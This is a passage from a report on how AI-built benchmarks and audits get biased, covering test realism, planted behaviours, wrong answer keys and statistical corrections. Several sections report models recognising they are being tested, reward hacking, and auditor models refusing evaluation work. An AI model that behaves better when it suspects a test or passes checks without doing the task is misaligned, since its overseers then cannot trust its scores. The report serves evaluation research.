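Planted behaviour also comes closest to measuring coverage. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation, and hid those instructions from the models that ran and judged the test. Bloom scored the altered models higher than the ordinary ones on nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

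The team used the same written description to plant each behaviour and to tell Bloom what to test. Nine out of ten is a good result for finding behaviours that someone has already named, but the experiment doesn't measure how often Bloom would find one that its user had described badly or never considered.

A test can miss even a well-described behaviour if the wrong model runs the conversations. When GPT-5 ran them, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one for growing cheerfulness, compared with about six points higher when other models ran them. The auditing model may also refuse to do the test. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 refused so often when testing whether models comply with harmful requests that two sets of tests had transcripts from only one experimental condition. The researchers had to leave both sets out of their main statistical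 analysis.

A model writing a test of political balance can cover the topic and still slant the questions. Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. When the team added politically charged examples to the instructions, the questions became more charged on both sides. Two developers could therefore both use Bloom to test "political balance" but ask models quite different questions.

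### Can the tested model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, in which case its score would overstate its safety. Model-written scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic compared the messages that Petri's auditors wrote in the role of a user with a large set of messages from real chats. The word "curious" was 233 times as common in the auditors' messages, and each message contained 5.8 times as many questions, even though the auditors had instructions to write like people, with lower-case letters and uneven spelling. Some scenarios also had dates from 2024, which a model with more recent training data could recognise as out of date.

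The simplest way to measure the problem is to count how often a model states that it is being tested. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote seeds to make them more believable and added a model that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced stated awareness by a median of 47.3% for Claude models, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the checking model alone. These figures exclude cases where a model recognises the test without mentioning it.

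A second measure avoids that problem. Researchers show a model a test transcript beside a transcript of real use and ask which is real. The *realism win rate* is how often the model picks the test as the real one, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments, and the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

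*Improving audit realism with inference-time compute* uses the tested model itself to make audits more realistic. Before the auditor sends a message, the tested model criticises its realism, then chooses between the original and a revised version. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of four models. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the tested model inside real coding software. Combining the two methods gave the best results, but the win rate stayed below 50%. The first method relies on the tested model to judge realism honestly, which is a reasonable assumption for current models but an awkward one for a safety test.

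The effect of recognition on the scores is less clear. Kissane and colleagues tested for *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a check without properly doing the task, and found no significant change in its rate when the tests became more realistic. With the critique method, scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but fell slightly for GPT-5.5, so no single correction would work for all three.

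Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests. The Petri 2.0 team moved the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but the transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity. The paper on the critique method suggests a similar problem for GPT-5.5, whose more realistic scenarios may also have been less harmful. Raters could check this by scoring how much harm each scenario invites before and after the changes, without seeing the model's responses.

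## How can the bias be detected and corrected?

Researchers can't tell from a benchmark score alone whether a model's role in building the test affected its score. They need a comparison, such as a version of the test written by another generator, a sample of unfiltered items, or answers that people have checked.

### Changing the generator

In a cross-generator test, several generators receive the same instructions and source material, and each writes a version of the benchmark. Every model then takes every version. Here is an invented result for three models that each wrote one version.

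| Tested model | Test by A | Test by B | Test by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 74% | 84% |
| B | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| C | 70% | 64% | 79% |

B seems to have an advantage on its own test. It is only 1 point behind A there, compared with 6 points behind on C's test, which neither A nor B wrote. B still scores lower on its own test than on the other two, but that test is also the hardest for A and C.

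A regression makes all these comparisons at once. It finds the values that best fit the equation

score = ability of the tested model + easiness of the generator's test + same-family advantage

where the last term applies only if the tested model and the generator belong to the same family. In this table, the advantage is 5 points. When each model has written one of the tests, the estimate is simply the average of the scores on the models' own tests (79%) minus the average of the other six (74%).

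Researchers usually run the regression on individual answers, which lets them control for an item's topic or length, as Kumarappan and colleagues did for *DevBench*. They also have to decide which models belong to the same family. If C learned from A's outputs but the researchers treat the two as unrelated, C's gains on A's test will make the advantage look smaller than it is. Including models that wrote none of the tests also helps, because their scores show how hard each version is.

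The regression doesn't need a human-written benchmark for comparison, so it avoids the contamination problem that affected some models in the seven-by-seven table by Yuan and colleagues. But it can't detect a bias that helps every model equally. If all the generators put the same false answers in their keys and all the tested models repeat them, the tests look easy.

A small sample can easily miss a real advantage. Suppose three generators write 200 items each, the models average 75%, and writing a test raises a model's score on it by 3 points. If the models' answers are independent, the estimated advantage has a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 points and would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each generator would have to write about 820 items. Fewer items would be enough if the models tended to find the same items hard, because the regression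 compares models on the same items. A study that finds no effect should report how large an effect it could have missed.

Xu and colleagues could use 200 texts per language because the effects they measured were large. They resampled the Bemba texts 10,000 times, and on each test the range of likely ranks for the model that wrote the test did not overlap with the other two models' ranges.

### Keeping some items unfiltered

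For a filtered test, the natural comparison is with the pool that the items came from. Builders can keep a random sample of the items that the filter removed and give it to every model along with the final test. They can then estimate each model's accuracy on the whole pool:

pool accuracy = share kept × accuracy on kept items + share removed × accuracy on removed items

In the earlier example of an unfair filter, models A, B and C each answered 80% of 1,000 items correctly, and the filter kept only the 200 that A failed. B scored 30% on those and C scored 60%. On the 800 removed items, B scored 92.5% and C scored 85%, so the formula gives 80% for both. Testing C on a random 200 of the removed items would estimate its accuracy on all 1,000 items to within about 4 points.

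The unfiltered sample is meant to show whether models related to the adversary lose more from filtering than other models do. It can do this even if it doesn't separate the best models, which is the problem that leads builders to filter the pool. A more serious drawback is that people have to check the answer keys of items that will never be in the final test. The sample must also be random, unlike TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions.

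Builders should also list the adversary models separately from the main ranking and mark their relatives, because the filter itself lowers their scores.

### Finding suspect items with item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item at the same time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to look for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items and fitted this equation:

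chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × S(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The value c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does.

On a sound item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the key is wrong, stronger models become less likely to match it, and d falls towards 0. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models did better. They then fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if 0 explained the answers better. They flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could fit.

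Leaving aside items where the better answer was a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspect items had the wrong answer key. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had the wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

These percentages come from verdicts by GPT-5.4, not people. It judged each key after reading strong models' arguments for and against it. Land and Bikel checked the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 identified many real faults but sometimes upheld a key when the answer was a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out of the set hardly changed which items looked suspect, but the other strong models may make the same mistakes.

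Most of the faults came from mechanical rules for deciding which answer was correct. RM-Bench, a test for judges, treats a response from GPT-4o as correct and creates the wrong one by inserting factual errors into a copy. In its hard chat items, the correct response is short and the wrong one is detailed, so the detailed one can be better despite its error. The method flagged 32% of these items. It flagged 21% of another set, in which a program had picked the correct response by checking a formal requirement. It flagged 10% of a set in which two language models had agreed on the labels, but less than 1% of the mathematics items adapted from GSM8K and MATH, which have definite answers.

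Other faults began as errors in MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, older benchmarks whose labels the builders of newer tests copied without checking. In some items, neither response was better. For example, one user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses refuse as if he had asked about domestic violence.

Researchers can use the same data to find which models benefit from wrong keys. On suspect items in the tests for judges, Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it had seen the data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Researchers could also check whether a generator and its relatives agree with suspect keys far more often than equally able models do. If so, the generator and its relatives are probably gaining points from the key's mistakes.

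Ranking items by how many of the ten best models missed them is simpler and works nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Both methods depend on having varied models. With only seven models, the precision of Land and Bikel's method in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

Neither method can find a false key that every model repeats. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, usually the one in the key. Any of those items with a false key would look easy. The method can also flag sound items when weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option. It is therefore suited to choosing which items people should check first, not to correcting the key automatically.

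### Correcting a score with an audit sample

The suspect items can't be used to correct a score directly, because errors are much more common among them than in the rest of the test. That requires an audit of randomly chosen items. *Prediction-powered inference* combines such an audit with the cheap scores on the full test:

corrected score = measured score on all items − average excess on audited items

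An audited item has an excess of +1 if the key wrongly marks the model's answer correct, −1 if it wrongly marks the answer incorrect, and 0 if it gives the right result.

Take model S from the earlier example of a faulty key. It scored 94% on 1,000 items, although its true accuracy was 88%. The key wrongly credited it 70 times and wrongly failed it 10 times. In a random audit of 200 items, people would find about 14 wrong credits and 2 wrong failures, which gives an excess of 12 ÷ 200, or 6 points. The corrected score is 88%, with a margin of

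1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.06²) ÷ 200) = 3.8 points

The 0.08 is the share of items on which the key gives the wrong result. If the researchers care only about these 1,000 items, not similar ones, the margin is about 3.4 points, because the audit has already covered a fifth of them.

The correction is unbiased however bad the key is, but its margin of error is wide. Separate audits of 200 items each for S and for T, the better model that scored below S, would give a margin of about 5.4 points on the gap between them. Their true gap is 6 points, so the audits would be only just large enough to detect it. Reducing the margin on one model's score to 1 point would mean auditing about 750 of the 1,000 items.

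*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to product search. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the estimated share of relevant products in the top four results had a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 other searches reduced it to 3.50, about the same as with 49 human-labelled searches. Adding only 3,000 worked nearly as well, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small human sample. Divekar warns that the human sample must come from the same kind of data as the rest. An audit of last year's items, for example, may not give the right correction for this year's.

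### How many human labels can a model save?

In the example, the 200 audited items alone would give a margin of error of 4.5 points. Using the key as well reduces it to 3.8 points, which would otherwise take about 76 more human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reduction in labeling is always small when the judge is no better than the model it judges. Their result also covers a key written by a model, since scoring answers against it is a form of judging.

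The largest possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If machine verdicts are unlimited, each human label does the work of

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, this factor can't exceed 2. At best, the judge halves the number of human labels, and no unbiased method of correction can do better.

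Suppose, for example, that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and its 100 errors are all rejections of correct answers. Even then, half of the 200 answers it rejects are correct. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

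In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The theorem applies to new models that may be better than any available judge, which are the models researchers most want help evaluating.

Uncorrected scores can also mislead. Dorner and colleagues describe a test with two possible answers per question, where one model writes the key and the tested models correctly answer every question that model gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers is marked as an error, so better models score lower and the ranking is the exact reverse of the true order.

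Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tried a different correction. They used human labels to measure how often a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers, then used those rates to estimate the tested model's accuracy from the judge's acceptance rate. They tried 56 pairings of judge and tested model on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

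The best case was GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model, where each human label was equivalent to 1.45 labels in a plain audit. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but this method would have needed four times as many human labels as a plain audit. A judge that accepts almost everything will look accurate if most answers are correct, even if it barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Prediction-powered inference avoids needing extra labels if researchers give less weight to a poor judge. With the best weight, it never does worse than human labels alone, although a very small audit may not be enough to find that weight.

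A better-designed sample can make accuracy estimates more precise without any judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence, then sampled 200 in proportion to the size of each group. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers were in one or two groups. Auditors could group items by Land and Bikel's suspicion score in the same way, as long as they weight each group by its share of the test.

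### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the reviewers' answers as the truth. If reviewers make mistakes, the corrected score has a bias that a larger audit won't remove. Choi and colleagues give the relationship as

observed accuracy = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

where s is how often reviewers accept a correct answer and f is how often they accept a wrong one. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, s is 97% and f is 10%, the reviewers will report 86.6%.

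Researchers who know s and f can recover the true figure:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − f) ÷ (s − f)

This gives 88% again, but dividing by 0.87 also widens the margin of error by about 15%. To estimate s and f, they need a set of items whose answers they have established more carefully, for example by having several experts resolve disagreements. If they don't know how reliable the reviewers are, one label per item generally isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy.

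Reviewers' mistakes are more harmful when they match the key's. Suppose the reviewers accept 30 of the 70 answers that the key wrongly credited to S. The audit then finds an average excess of 3 points instead of 6, and puts S at 91%. This could easily happen if the reviewers looked at the key first or asked a related model for help. The correction by Choi and colleagues would not fix this, because for judges it assumes that human and machine errors are independent once the true answer is known. Reviewers should work out each answer before they see the key or any model's response.

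### Mixing generators

Some methods try to prevent the bias while the test is being built. Yuan and colleagues' method, Silencer, has several generators work on one benchmark:

1. Each generator proposes topics and other features for the questions, and every generator then draws on the combined list.
2. After a generator writes a question, a randomly chosen generator rewords it. This is *cross-paraphrasing*.
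3. All the generators answer the question. The one that wrote it compares their answers and reasoning with its own, and can then change the key. This is *label calibration*.
4. The builders combine the generators' tests, taking more items from tests whose scores agree with those of the combined test. They recalculate these weights until they stop changing.

The average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

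The table gives the self-bias after each stage for the main way of generating questions.

| Stage | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| After shared topics, rewording and label calibration | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| After mixing the tests equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| After weighting the mix | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

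Mixing the tests accounts for more than half of the improvement in every subject, so builders could get most of the benefit without the other steps. The number of generators matters more than the number of questions. Self-bias after equal mixing fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven, but stayed at about 0.021 when the number of questions per subtopic rose from 50 to 200. Weighting made almost no difference with three generators, probably because three tests are too few to show which one is the outlier.

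Mixing items from several generators makes each one's advantage smaller and gives the others a similar one. Suppose seven equally good models each gain 7 points on the items they wrote. If each wrote a seventh of the test, each gains 1 point overall, and none has an advantage over the others. An equally good eighth model that wrote nothing would score 1 point lower. Silencer's self-bias figure captures only part of such a penalty, because some of the reference models it compares the generators with also wrote test items.

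Mixing also can't remove errors that all the generators share. After label calibration, self-bias was close to zero, but the share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, had risen only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Suppose seven generators build a test of 1,000 items, and all seven give the same false answer to 40 of them. Label calibration won't correct those 40 keys, because all seven generators give the same answer. If each generator answers 900 of the other items correctly, it scores 94% with a true accuracy of 90%. They all gain the same 4 points, so comparing them with one another shows no self-bias. A new model that answers those 900 and the 40 correctly scores only 90%, although its true accuracy is 94%.

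Adding generators helps only if one of them produces the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share many errors, even across developers, which makes this less likely for the hardest items. The weighting step can worsen the problem, because a generator that is right when the others are wrong will agree less with the combined test and may contribute fewer items. Correcting these shared errors requires evidence from outside the group of generators.

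### Choosing more varied texts

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the advantage a model gets from its narrow writing habits when it generates the test. They measured how much each text's character sequences overlapped with those of the five most similar texts by the same model. From 200 texts per model, they compared the 50 most varied with the 50 most alike and with a random 50. A separate program scored the translations, so the figures below reflect only the effect of writing the test. A more negative figure means the model ranked better on its own texts.

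| Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

For all three models, the most varied texts produced less self-bias than the most similar ones. Without the filter, though, builders would use something like the random texts, and the filter left about four-fifths of the bias those texts produced for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues write that the filter worked best for those two models and only modestly for Claude, but in their figures Claude's result changed the most.

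When the models also judged the translations, filtering for varied texts significantly reduced self-bias for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. This filtering only requires builders to generate about four times as many texts as they need, but it can't correct a biased judge or an incorrect answer key.

### Computing the answer with code

A program can supply the outside evidence that a group of models lacks. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an existing mathematics problem into a question template, a program that picks valid numbers, and a program that calculates the answer. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives away 2, the template replaces the numbers with n and k, and the answer program returns n − k. The programs must reproduce the original problem's known answer before the builders use them. The programs can then produce any number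 of new versions of the problem at almost no cost.

Experts with doctorates solved 209 of these new versions without seeing the code and agreed with every answer, so the true error rate is probably below 1.4%. Preparing all 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, cost about $100.

The method was much less reliable for harder problems that a model made by changing the original calculation. These have no known answer to check the program against. In the first review, experts accepted only 75.4% of 2,299 such problems, although all had passed the automatic checks. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, such as whether a value had to be a whole number. Some questions had two possible readings, and others used numbers that made the problem trivial. After repairs and another review, 95.1% were usable.

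Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 choose the hardest of up to five versions of each problem. Experts accepted 65% of the selected problems in the first review, compared with 72% of the unselected problems from the same three sources. The selected set was small, but one would expect a lower rate if choosing hard problems also selects faulty ones.

Running code greatly reduces the risk that a key will repeat a model's wrong answer, because the model never has to solve the problem itself. The model can still misread the question, write a program for the wrong problem, and misread the question in the same way when it takes the test. Because GPT-5 wrote the programs, served as judge and was one of the 16 tested models, the team repeated part of the experiment with two other models writing the programs. The method works only for questions that a program can answer, which excludes most tests of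 safety and values.

### What should a benchmark's authors disclose?

Readers can judge these risks only if they know how the builders used models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) sets a good example. The paper discloses that experts scored only 15 of the 54 folders of code in its reference set, and that a model adjusted to match those experts labelled the other 39. Authors should disclose:

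- the name and version of every model that filtered items, wrote questions, options or keys, judged answers, or helped with repairs
- the rule for keeping items, the number of items before and after filtering, and scores on a random unfiltered sample
- the share of answer keys that came from a model, and what evidence supports them
- how they drew the audit sample, the error rate with its margin, and whether reviewers saw the key or used AI tools
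- separate scores for models that helped build the test, with their relatives marked, and for each generator's items if there were several
- every model's answer to every item, so that others can look for suspect keys and shared errors
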